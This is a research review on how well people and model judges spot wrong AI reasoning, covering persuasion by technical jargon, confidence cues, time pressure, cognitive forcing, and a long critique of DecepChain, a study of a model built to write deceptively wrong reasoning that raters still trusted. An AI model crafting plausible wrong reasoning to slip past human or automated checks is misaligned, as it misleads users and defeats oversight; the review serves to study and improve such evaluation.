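| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
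|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The gap between the ratings of the good and bad explanations shrank from 0.87 to 0.21, mostly because the students, like the experts in 2008, disliked the irrelevant addition to the good explanation. But this was a single example, and the ratings varied a lot from year to year.

The second replication is the better test of the two because it covered a wider range of material. It used 18 findings and 430 people with varying levels of expertise. Good explanations got higher ratings than bad ones whether or not they mentioned the brain. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and its effect didn't differ significantly between good and bad explanations. That looks more like a general readiness to approve than a weaker ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

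*Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce an earlier study's finding that pictures of brains make scientific claims more convincing.

Mathematics can have a similar effect to neuroscience. In 2012, Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of them. The sentence contained the equation T_PP = T_0 − fT_0d_f² − fT_Pd_f, which made no sense there. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, people from fields such as the humanities and education rated the abstract with the equation higher, but people with degrees in maths, science and technology didn't. Because the experiment measured only approval and included no deliberately bad abstract for comparison, it can't show whether the equation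 also made people worse at recognising bad research.

In both lines of research, the technical content most impressed the people who were least able to see that it was irrelevant. A language model can add such content to almost anything. For example, it could call the coat's price cut and price rise "inverse operations on a common base", which would probably make the wrong answer of 100 sound better to many readers.

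### When surface features are good clues

Readers who can't check an argument may still be right to pay attention to its surface features. A friend who says "I'm sure" is probably right more often than one who says "I think so", and someone who writes fluently about the frontal lobe has probably studied it. Most of the experiments above removed such connections by assigning labels, lengths and tones without regard to quality. This is a good way to test whether readers respond to a feature, but it doesn't show that relying on that feature is a bad habit outside the laboratory.

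How much a feature should count depends on how much more often it comes with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds that an answer is right, given the feature = odds without that information × (share of right answers with the feature / share of wrong answers with the feature)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it says "I'm sure" with 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The phrase is twice as common among right answers, so an answer with it is right 67% of the time, compared with 25% for an answer without it. Now suppose the developer tells the model to always sound sure, and it says "I'm sure" with every answer. An answer with the phrase is then right only 50% of the time. Readers who learned to rely on the phrase before the change will trust too many wrong answers, and they can't detect the change from the text of an answer.

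Steyvers and colleagues compared people's judgements with the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. The model's confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read ordinary explanations. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy. They did not get more of the multiple-choice questions right, presumably because people who know an answer is doubtful still don't know which other answer is correct.

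Some features help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the writer's habits. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers, some right and some wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Adding links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

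A contradiction is a good clue because contradictory statements can't both be true, so at least one step must be wrong. A source is useful if readers can open it and check the claim against something the model didn't write. Length, confidence and technical vocabulary don't bear directly on correctness, so they are informative only if they are harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. This is often true of people, since learning to write like a neuroscientist takes years, and someone who has learned usually knows some neuroscience. But a language model can write a long, confident and technical explanation for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one.

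The link between a feature of the trace and correctness can also fail to hold when a reader moves to a new subject or model. A reader might correctly learn that one model writes long traces when it is being careful, then apply the rule to another model that writes at length when it is stuck. To tell whether readers give such a feature too much weight, a researcher needs to know how often it accompanies right and wrong answers from the model being read. By that test, the readers who judged exam answers in Palod and colleagues' study gave too much weight to how helpful they found the trace.

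## Do people judge better when they have more time?

In experiments that vary the time limit, people usually judge somewhat better when they have more time. The improvement ranges from slight to large, and it seems to depend on whether the task gives them anything useful to do with the extra seconds. A reader of model-written reasoning, for example, could look past a confident tone and check the steps.

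### Six seconds for a headline

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed each of 760 Americans 32 news headlines styled as Facebook posts, half of them true. Participants earned five pence for every headline they judged correctly. About half of the participants had 6 seconds per headline and lost the bonus for that headline if they ran over. The others had no time limit.

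| | No limit | 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines judged correctly | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| Discrimination (d′), unfamiliar headlines | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Response bias (c), unfamiliar headlines | 0.39 | 0.34 |

People with a time limit each made about one more mistake in 32 headlines. The drop in d′ was probably between 0.18 and 0.34, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and the time limit changed that tendency (c) only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

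From the values of d′ and c, we can work out that people would call about 38% of unfamiliar headlines true without the time limit and 39% with it. These figures are close because hurried people believed fewer true headlines but more false ones. A study that reported only how many headlines people believed would therefore have missed the effect of the time limit. An average trust rating could likewise stay the same while readers got worse at spotting mistakes.

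The 6-second limit was also mild. In a pilot with no limit, the median verdict took 6.9 seconds, so the limit gave people 87% of their usual time. But 30 seconds is only about 40% of the time an average reader takes to read a 300-word trace.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) used the two-response method, in which people give a quick answer and then an unhurried one. Of its 1,635 participants, some judged political headlines and others judged neutral ones. For the quick answer, they had 7 seconds, about the average reading time, and had to remember a pattern of dots while they judged. After thinking, they believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones as before.

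Thinking also didn't make people more partisan. They rated headlines that suited their party as more accurate than headlines that didn't, but the gap was the same in the first and final answers. This is evidence against the theory that people use deliberation to defend what they already want to believe.

If belief in false headlines falls and belief in true ones stays the same, both d′ and c rise. Suppose people always believe 65% of true headlines, but the share of false ones they believe falls from 30% to 20%. Then d′ rises from 0.91 to 1.23, and c rises from 0.07 to 0.23. So in Bago and colleagues' experiment, thinking seems to have made people more discerning and more sceptical, while Sultan and colleagues found only the increase in discernment.

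The difference may come from the designs. People who are asked the same question twice could take that as a sign that their first answer needs another look, and so become more sceptical. Bago and colleagues also compared the hurried first answers with those of a separate group who answered only once, without a time limit. The hurried people believed more false headlines but fewer of the true headlines that favoured the other party, which is closer to Sultan and colleagues' result. Both experiments support the conclusion that more time helps people tell true headlines from false ones, but the evidence that it makes them more sceptical is weaker.

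For headlines that were neutral or favoured the other party, a hurried first answer also left people worse at telling true from false in their final answers than people who answered only once. A researcher who collects a quick rating and then a slow one from the same readers may therefore underestimate how much time helps.

### AI advice against the clock

People judging an AI's answer can also save time by accepting it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 316 people, who prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed.

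| | Accuracy, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The accuracy scores give half marks for an inferior medicine, and "flawed advice" includes both inferior and wrong recommendations.

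When people without the AI hurried, their accuracy fell by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 13. Accuracy fell by only 3 points for people who saw the advice with the puzzle, because most of the advice was good. They also gave about 1.1 correct answers a minute instead of 0.6. That trade-off is good if mistakes do little harm. But they followed flawed advice much more often, which is a serious problem if their job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

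In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off for the same 159 people every five minutes. The timer had no significant effect on how often people followed flawed advice when the advice appeared with the puzzle. One reason may be that people kept hurrying after the timer disappeared.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI-assisted pathology. Its 28 participants averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it on an index of how much the AI's advice influenced their answers. More experienced participants relied on the advice less. The index doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that participants judged worse.

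Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, combined time limits with incentives and explanations. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, a task on which people normally do little better than guessing. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. They earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For some reviews they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer, and for others they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents. One group saw no explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw a short justification by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote each justification for a verdict it was given, and could have justified the opposite verdict too.

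The effects were small and mixed. The threat of losing money made people who saw highlighted words more willing to accept good advice, but it made people who saw ChatGPT's justifications worse at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

The time limit slightly lowered accuracy. In both groups with explanations, hurried people were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and more likely to switch when it was wrong. They seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as in the experiment with headlines. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, but greater reliance should have made them switch more often in both cases.

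### Time, prompting and tools

Participants in the hotel experiment took about 30 seconds when they had no time limit, but only 20 seconds on average when they had 30. The limit apparently made them rush more than they needed to. The threat of losing money instead made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, but their accuracy barely changed.

A study that gives readers "more time" may therefore change any of four things:

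- the seconds available, which the researcher sets
- the seconds used, which the reader decides
- the instruction to check, which can be a general warning or a question about a particular step
- the means to check, such as a calculator, a test run of some code, or a source to look up

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, show how hard these can be to separate. They interviewed eight undergraduates for about an hour each. The students judged four arguments by other students for the claim that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. Only one of the arguments was a valid proof. The students read all four one by one, then went through them again, and could take as long as they liked. This gives 32 verdicts at each of four points:

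| | Start of first reading | End of first reading | Start of second reading | End of second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Correct verdicts rose from 47% to 81%, but wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six. Most of the improvement came from students who had been unsure, and the interviewer didn't accept "unsure" as a final verdict. If students had guessed in the nine cases where they were initially unsure, they would probably have started with 19 or 20 correct verdicts, and the gain would have been six or seven instead of eleven.

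The students became better judges, not just more suspicious. All eight accepted the valid proof by the end, up from five at the start. Excluding unsure verdicts, they accepted invalid arguments 8 times out of 18 at the start and 6 times out of 24 at the end.

It is less clear that time was responsible. Selden and Selden give much of the credit to the interviewer, who kept asking questions without saying which arguments were valid. One student read out an argument that assumed its own conclusion, like the flawed n² proof in Inglis and Alcock's study, and thought it was a proof. The interviewer asked her to explain her reasoning, then asked whether the argument was good enough, and then whether she had finished. She began another explanation, broke off, thought in silence for 30 seconds and changed her mind. Another student spent 15 minutes rereading a different invalid argument and then accepted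 it.

Two anecdotes can't settle this, and the study had no comparison group that spent an hour with the arguments without being questioned. The interviewer also taught the students' course and explained some conventions of proof writing during the interviews, so teaching may account for part of the improvement. Still, questions like these may help more than a general instruction to check, which hardly changed how people read proofs in Panse, Alcock and Inglis's study.

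| Experiment | Time available | Time used | Prompting | Means to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sultan and colleagues | 6 seconds or no limit | Median of 6.9 seconds in a pilot without a limit | Same for everyone | The headline post and general knowledge |
| Swaroop and colleagues, without AI | 60 seconds recommended, or no timer | 44 or 86 seconds | Same for everyone | All the rules on screen |
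| Haduong and Smith, time limit | 30 seconds or no limit | 20 or 30 seconds | Same for everyone | The review's wording |
| Haduong and Smith, threat of loss | No limit | 40% more on the first answer | A penalty for mistakes | The review's wording |
| Selden and Selden | No limit | About an hour for the interview | Repeated questions | A fact sheet and paper |

Time mattered most when people had the information or knowledge to make use of it. Participants who solved the alien puzzles alone had everything they needed on the screen, and hurrying lowered their scores by 15 points. People who judged headlines had little to go on beyond what they already knew, and hurrying lowered their scores by only 3 points. People who judged hotel reviews mostly didn't know what a fake one looks like, and extra time helped them very little. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in other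 ways and some time limits were stricter than others. But it fits the findings on reading proofs, where extra time alone did little to help the undergraduates.

### How extra time can raise trust in a mistake

More time can even make a reader more likely to trust a wrong solution. Suppose a reader finds the mistake with probability v and then rejects the solution. If they don't find it, they trust the solution with probability p, which depends on how plausible it seems. The false acceptance rate is then

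F = (1 − v) × p.

Extra time may raise both the chance that a reader finds a mistake (v) and the chance that they trust the solution if they miss it (p). Suppose a reader gets partway through a long solution in 30 seconds, with v at 10% and p at 50%. Their chance of trusting the flawed solution (F) is then 45%. With three minutes, they finish the solution and find it thorough and fluent, so p rises to 80%. If they only read, v stays at 10% and F rises to 72%. If they also check the steps and v rises to 50%, F falls to 40%. In this example, extra time increases F unless it raises v to at least 44%.

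There are three reasons to expect p to rise with reading time. Some hurried readers may withhold their trust only because they haven't finished. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident, and readers have to finish a long explanation to feel its full effect. More time can also strengthen the influence of familiarity. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people were much more likely to believe headlines that seemed familiar, and this tendency was slightly stronger without the time limit. Sultan and colleagues suggest that time pressure may interfere with the feeling of ease that familiar material produces.

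Other experiments on AI advice have had mixed results. In one by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, people answered a question and then saw an AI's recommendation. With less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less, presumably because they stuck with their own answer. In another, by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time helped people move away from the AI's suggestion and use their own knowledge. None of these experiments varied how long people had to read a wrong reasoning trace, so the backfiring effect is still a prediction.

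People may also use extra time differently if they already have an answer in front of them. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all.

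The extra 20 minutes improved essays greatly for people who started without the chatbot, but only modestly for people who had it from the start. The second group didn't remember the documents much better with more time either, which suggests that they didn't spend the extra time studying them. When time was short, though, having the chatbot from the start led to better essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so these differences wouldn't have been visible from the ratings. A reader who starts with a finished trace is in much the same position as the people who started with the chatbot, although checking a solution is a different task from writing an essay.

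### Making people think first

Designers can try to make people spend time thinking before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly three times out of four.

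Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. The table combines the three forcing designs, whose results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
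| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It also brought no real improvement overall, as the total score rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those should have added nearly 5 points to the total. People must have lost about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made them warier of good advice as well as bad.

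The evidence that the forcing designs made users less satisfied is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People found these designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings alone would probably show the AI's suggestion immediately.

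Forcing may help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that it helped more among people who enjoy mental effort. In Swaroop and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the hurried alien puzzles, people who often followed flawed advice scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. For everyone else, answering first mostly just took longer.

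The simplest way to do this with a reasoning trace would be to have readers work out an answer before they see the model's. Someone who has already calculated that the coat costs 96 has a reason to look for a mistake in the "cancel" solution, even with only a few seconds left.

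## What can a 30-second "Trust / Don't trust" study show?

A study that gives people 30 seconds to mark each solution "Trust" or "Don't trust" can show which solutions look acceptable at a glance. *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses this method to argue that people can't reliably tell wrong reasoning from ordinary reasoning. It describes the rating procedure in enough detail to work out what the numbers mean.

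Fifteen people with degrees in engineering, mathematics or related subjects judged 720 solutions to problems from six sets, ranging from primary-school word problems to olympiad questions. A third of the solutions came from an ordinary model and a third from a model built to answer wrongly. The rest came from a comparison method that tended to leave obviously out-of-place text in its solutions. Each rater judged 150 solutions, for a total of 2,250 verdicts, or about three per solution.

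Five new raters later did the same task with a three-minute limit. The table gives the share of solutions that raters trusted, first with 30 seconds and then with three minutes:

| Problem set | Ordinary model | Model built to answer wrongly | Out-of-place text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school problems) | 87% → 81% | 70% → 96% | 50% → 54% |
| MATH500 | 88% → 95% | 65% → 95% | 49% → 65% |
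| Minerva | 90% → 89% | 64% → 93% | 56% → 67% |
| AMC 2023 | 85% → 86% | 77% → 75% | 47% → 64% |
| AIME 2024 | 77% → 86% | 79% → 76% | 44% → 66% |
| OlympiadBench | 87% → 90% | 78% → 83% | 45% → 67% |
| Average of the six sets | 86% → 88% | 72% → 86% | 48% → 64% |

The best-supported finding is that, with 30 seconds, raters trusted the deliberately wrong solutions more than the ones with out-of-place text (the last two columns). This held in all six sets, by an average of 24 percentage points. The same people judged both kinds, so the difference can't come from some raters being more lenient. Wrong reasoning evidently passes a quick look much more often when nothing in it looks strange. It is much harder to tell whether raters believed the wrong answers, and whether they would have trusted correct ones more.

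### Judging the process, not the result

The instruction sheet told raters to judge the reasoning rather than the final answer, go with their first instinct and "not read line by line". They were to choose "Trust" if the reasoning was coherent, went step by step and had no major leaps or contradictions, even if it led to a wrong number, and "Don't Trust" if it was shaky, even if the number was right.

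Under these rules, a rater who knows that the coat costs 96 could still press "Trust" on the "cancel" solution without believing its answer, because the solution is short, clear and doesn't contradict itself. A high trust rate therefore partly shows that raters followed the instructions. Shen and colleagues describe the wrong solutions as "misleading human evaluators", but we can't tell from the verdicts how many evaluators were misled.

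The instructions are also hard to follow. Raters were told not to read carefully, so they could easily miss a contradiction between the third line and the ninth. The time limit is unclear too, since it is 30 seconds in the paper and 20 on the instruction sheet. At an average reading speed, a rater would read 120 words in 30 seconds and 80 words in 20 seconds.

In *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, Heit and Rotello (2005) tested how much the wording of the question could matter by showing two groups the same short arguments. They asked one group whether the premises made the conclusion necessarily true, and the other whether the premises made it plausible. The first experiment had 80 participants and used abstract arguments such as "Jill does D and Jill does R, therefore Jill does D". The second had 96 and used arguments about categories, such as birds and robins.

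| Experiment and question | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: necessarily true? | 89% | 22% | 1.68 |
| First: plausible? | 93% | 55% | 0.93 |
| Second: necessarily true? | 92% | 24% | 1.69 |
| Second: plausible? | 88% | 57% | 0.78 |

Asking about plausibility more than doubled acceptance of the invalid arguments, but accepting them often wasn't a mistake. If all robins have some property, it is quite plausible that all birds have it, even though it doesn't logically follow.

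The experiments tested whether people judge validity and plausibility on a single scale of argument strength, with a higher threshold for validity. If they did, d′ should have been the same for both questions, but it was only about half as high for plausibility. People seem to weigh different things when they answer the two questions, so correcting plausibility ratings for leniency probably won't turn them into estimates of soundness.

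Instructions don't always have such a large effect. In *CounterCount* (2026), people counted features in pictures, such as the legs of an animal, some of which had an unusual number. On the altered pictures, people who got no warning were 97.5% accurate, and people who were told that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw were 97.8% accurate. The task was so easy that a warning could hardly improve accuracy. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of the instruction because both groups had the same pictures and question. Shen and colleagues had no second group with different instructions, so we can't tell how much their instructions affected the trust rates.

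### Trusted compared with what?

Shen and colleagues picked 20 questions at random from each set and used whatever solutions the ordinary model wrote, whether or not they were correct. On AIME 2024, a hard American competition for secondary-school students, the model was right about 13% of the time, yet raters trusted 77% of its solutions.

We can work out a minimum for how many of the wrong ones they trusted. Suppose the model was right on 12.7% of the sampled questions, its average on the full set, and raters trusted every correct solution. They must then have trusted

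(77.2 − 12.7) / (100 − 12.7) ≈ 74%

of the wrong ones. If they rejected any correct solutions, the figure is higher. For comparison, they trusted 79% of the solutions from the model built to answer wrongly. On this set, then, the study mostly compares one collection of wrong solutions with another, and finds that raters trusted both about equally. "As trusted as ordinary output" is a fair description of that result, but it doesn't mean "as trusted as correct output".

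On the easier sets, raters trusted the ordinary model's solutions more, by 17 points on GSM8K, 23 on MATH500 and 25 on Minerva. They may have noticed errors, or the two models may have written in slightly different styles. To find out, a researcher would need to compare ratings of correct and wrong solutions written in the same style.

### How precise are the percentages?

Each set supplied 20 questions for each of two versions of the model, or 40 solutions of each kind. If we count each solution as one observation, the usual 95% margin of error is

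1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n],

where p is the share trusted and n is the number of solutions. For 40 solutions and 70% trust, it is about 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%.

The published percentages may be less precise than that. They match counts of only 54 to 65 verdicts for each kind of solution in each set, but 2,250 verdicts spread evenly over the 18 combinations would give 125 each. The table probably covers only one of the two versions, with 20 solutions in each cell and a margin of about 20 points.

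A difference between two percentages is less certain than either of them. On AIME 2024, raters trusted the deliberately wrong solutions 2 points more than the ordinary ones. Even with 40 solutions of each kind, the margin on this difference is 18 points, so raters could favour ordinary solutions by 16 points or wrong ones by 20. The result therefore doesn't show that raters trust both kinds equally. To show that trust in two kinds of solution differs by no more than about 5 points, a researcher would need roughly 650 solutions of each kind.

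The average over all six sets is more precise. It puts the ordinary solutions 13 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 10 points if each cell had 20 solutions. This suggests that raters could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, even though they had only 30 seconds and were told to ignore the answer.

Counting all 2,250 verdicts as separate observations would be a mistake, because three raters who trust the same well-written solution have told us about only one solution. In 1973, the psychologist Clark described a version of this mistake, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains with a thought experiment. One experimenter picks some nouns and some verbs, tests people on them, and finds that nouns score significantly higher. Another experimenter picks different words and finds the opposite, also significantly. Each has good evidence only about the words they picked, not about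 nouns and verbs in general.

Verdicts by the same person are related too. A rater who presses "Trust" on almost everything adds up to 150 lenient verdicts to the data. If each rater gives m verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then N verdicts are worth only about

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Take the 750 verdicts on one kind of solution, 50 from each of 15 raters. With a modest correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 127 independent verdicts, and the margin of error at 70% trust grows from 3 points to 8.

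General leniency mostly cancels out when the same people judge both kinds of solution, but differences in taste don't. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this when they audited their own study. Three people had rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The usual test found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the differences was significant.

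The raters had different preferences. On a five-point scale, one gave an extra third of a point for each additional emoji, while another gave nothing extra. Dropping one rater changed the winning model in two cases out of three. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters scoring the same sentences. They also found that with only three raters, no number of extra sentences would be enough, because extra sentences don't average out the differences between raters.

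Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of automatic summaries and found that 58 didn't report how many people did the rating. They then simulated studies of equally good systems, in which a test at the usual 5% level should find a false difference one time in 20. Tests that ignored which rater made each judgement found one up to eight times as often, and the error was worst when a few people did all the rating.

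A researcher can avoid this problem by claiming less. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, gives an example in which the scores from a panel of three models have a reliability of 0.93 if the three stand for language models in general, and 0.98 if the claim is only about those three. Either figure is legitimate if the researcher says which claim it supports. Shen and colleagues write about "human trust", which is a claim about far more people than the 15 in their study.

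### Three minutes instead of 30 seconds

With three minutes per solution, raters trusted the deliberately wrong solutions more in four of the six sets, and the average rose from 72% to 86%. Shen and colleagues conclude that such reasoning "remains persuasive even under more careful human inspection".

Extra time may have backfired here because readers spent it reading rather than checking. But there are other possible explanations, and they may all be partly right.

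The three-minute raters were different people, and they may simply have been more lenient. Their trust was 14 points higher for deliberately wrong solutions and 15 points higher for solutions with out-of-place text. I can't see why careful inspection would make out-of-place text more convincing, but leniency would explain both increases. Trust in the ordinary solutions was only 2 points higher, perhaps because it was already high.

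A gap of this size between panels wouldn't be unusual. Suppose individual raters' trust rates typically vary by 15 points (one standard deviation). The difference between a random panel of 15 people and a random panel of five then has a margin of error of

1.96 × 15 × √(1/15 + 1/5) ≈ 15 points,

even if time makes no difference at all.

The study also had little data. In four of the sets, the three-minute percentages are consistent with only 20 to 28 verdicts for each kind of solution. If all the verdicts were independent, chance would produce each of the 26- to 30-point rises on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva less than once in 100 times. But five raters each supplied about a fifth of the verdicts, so one or two trusting people can change a percentage substantially.

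Finally, Shen and colleagues mention no change to the instructions. If the new raters got the same sheet, they were still told to go with their first instinct and not to read line by line, so they had no reason to spend the extra two and a half minutes checking the solution. Raters who still skimmed for 30 seconds and pressed "Trust" would have checked it no more carefully than before.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that careful readers would be fooled, although they might be. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the panel, a researcher would have to recruit all the raters together and assign each of them to one of the two time limits at random.

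### Is a search for errors unrealistic?

Shen and colleagues anticipate the complaint that 30 seconds is too short. They argue that users rarely have the right answer to compare with, and that most people who ask ChatGPT a question don't check the response in detail. They say that giving raters unlimited time and asking them to find errors "will no longer reflect this realistic scenario".

This is a reasonable defence of the time limit if users really do skim, which studies of user behaviour would need to test. If they do, a study of first impressions should give raters little time. Asking raters to look for mistakes would measure how well they check when told to, which may be much better than how well they normally check.

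Realism doesn't justify the instructions. A person who asks ChatGPT for the price of a coat wants the right price, and would hardly trust a clear explanation that led to the wrong one. A realistic reader is in a hurry but still cares whether the answer is right, and Shen and colleagues told their raters not to. Realism also doesn't explain why the comparison solutions should mix right and wrong answers. Users don't know which answers are right, but a researcher can know without telling the raters.

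Park and colleagues' study of moral verdicts shows that a study can stay close to a quick look and still have a ground truth. They knew which traces contained planted errors, and they asked a simple yes-or-no question about errors to capture the light scrutiny people give an explanation they are skimming. The question doesn't perfectly imitate ordinary use, because it mentions errors.

### A model in place of the reader

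Shen and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the solutions. They asked it whether the reasoning "seems reasonable, even if the final answer is wrong", and told it that missing conditions and small calculation mistakes were acceptable. The model approved an average of 90% of the deliberately wrong solutions across the six sets.

The researchers checked this result in two ways. The average was 88% when they removed the sentence that allowed errors, and also 88% when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with the more capable GPT-5. They conclude that the result doesn't depend on the wording or the judge. But the first check removed only one of the permissions, and the prompt apparently still told the model to overlook a wrong final answer. In the second check, GPT-5 got the same lenient question, and there is no reason to expect a more capable model to answer a different one.

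*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model judge. The judge was supposed to count false claims made by AI agents, but it also counted cases where an agent merely reported a colleague's false claim. Changing the judge didn't fix this because the fault was in the question. Three capable judges made the same mistake when their labels were scored in the original way.

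The model's scores don't appear to support the human ones. A stand-in for human readers should give high scores where they do. The model's acceptance rate for deliberately wrong solutions was highest on GSM8K, at 99.9%, where people trusted 70%. It was lowest on OlympiadBench, at 84%, where people trusted 78%. Across the six sets, the correlation between the model's rates and the human ones is about −0.6. Six pairs are too few to establish that people and the model disagree, but they show no sign of agreement.

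Close agreement between the human raters and the model wouldn't have been conclusive either. Both had similar instructions to overlook wrong answers, so their agreement could show only that the solutions look orderly. Similarly, two examiners who both grade essays on handwriting may agree perfectly without assessing the arguments.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, make the general point with an experiment on seven model judges. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and change it when an edit alters what the judge is supposed to evaluate. The most stable judges scored 0.945 on the first test but only 0.319 on the second. Judges that all miss the same important changes will agree closely with each other.

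Mathematical solutions pose the same difficulty. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three model judges on 720 solutions. The judges did not detect the error when researchers put a wrong number into an intermediate step but left the final answer correct. They accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the unedited solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the edited ones.

Two of the judges accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong. But when the researchers carried the wrong value through the whole solution, so that the steps matched the answer, acceptance rose again, to 25% for one judge and 54% for the other, even though this version contained more errors. The two judges seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning agreed with its conclusion.

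*C2-Faith* (2026) offers a clue to what happens in such cases. When the model o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, its explanation tended to use phrases like "directly follows" and to lack the critical language it used when it caught an error. The steps it wrongly accepted also contained unusually many procedural words, such as "let", "substitute" and "cancel". This looks a lot like judging by plausibility, but the evidence is only suggestive, since a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The coat solution would be a good way to test this.

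A model judge can still save work once researchers have tested it on solutions with known errors and compared its verdicts with people's answers to the same question about the same solutions. The human ratings need checking as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that differed only in wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. A model that matched those ratings perfectly would be just as inconsistent.

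### A better study

Most of these problems have fairly cheap remedies:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| "Trust" can mean "clearly laid out" | Ask separately about the layout, the steps and the answer |
| The comparison solutions are a mixture of right and wrong | Select solutions by correctness, and have experts mark the faulty steps |
| Correct and wrong solutions may differ in style | Pair them by problem, length and layout |
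| Different panels worked under the two time limits | Recruit everyone together and assign the limits at random |
| Extra time came without a reason to check | Test each time limit with each instruction |
| A few people gave many verdicts each | Use more people and fewer verdicts from each |
| The paper and the instruction sheet give different limits | Show one limit everywhere, and record the time people use |
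| The model judge had similar permission to overlook errors | Test the judge on known errors before using it |

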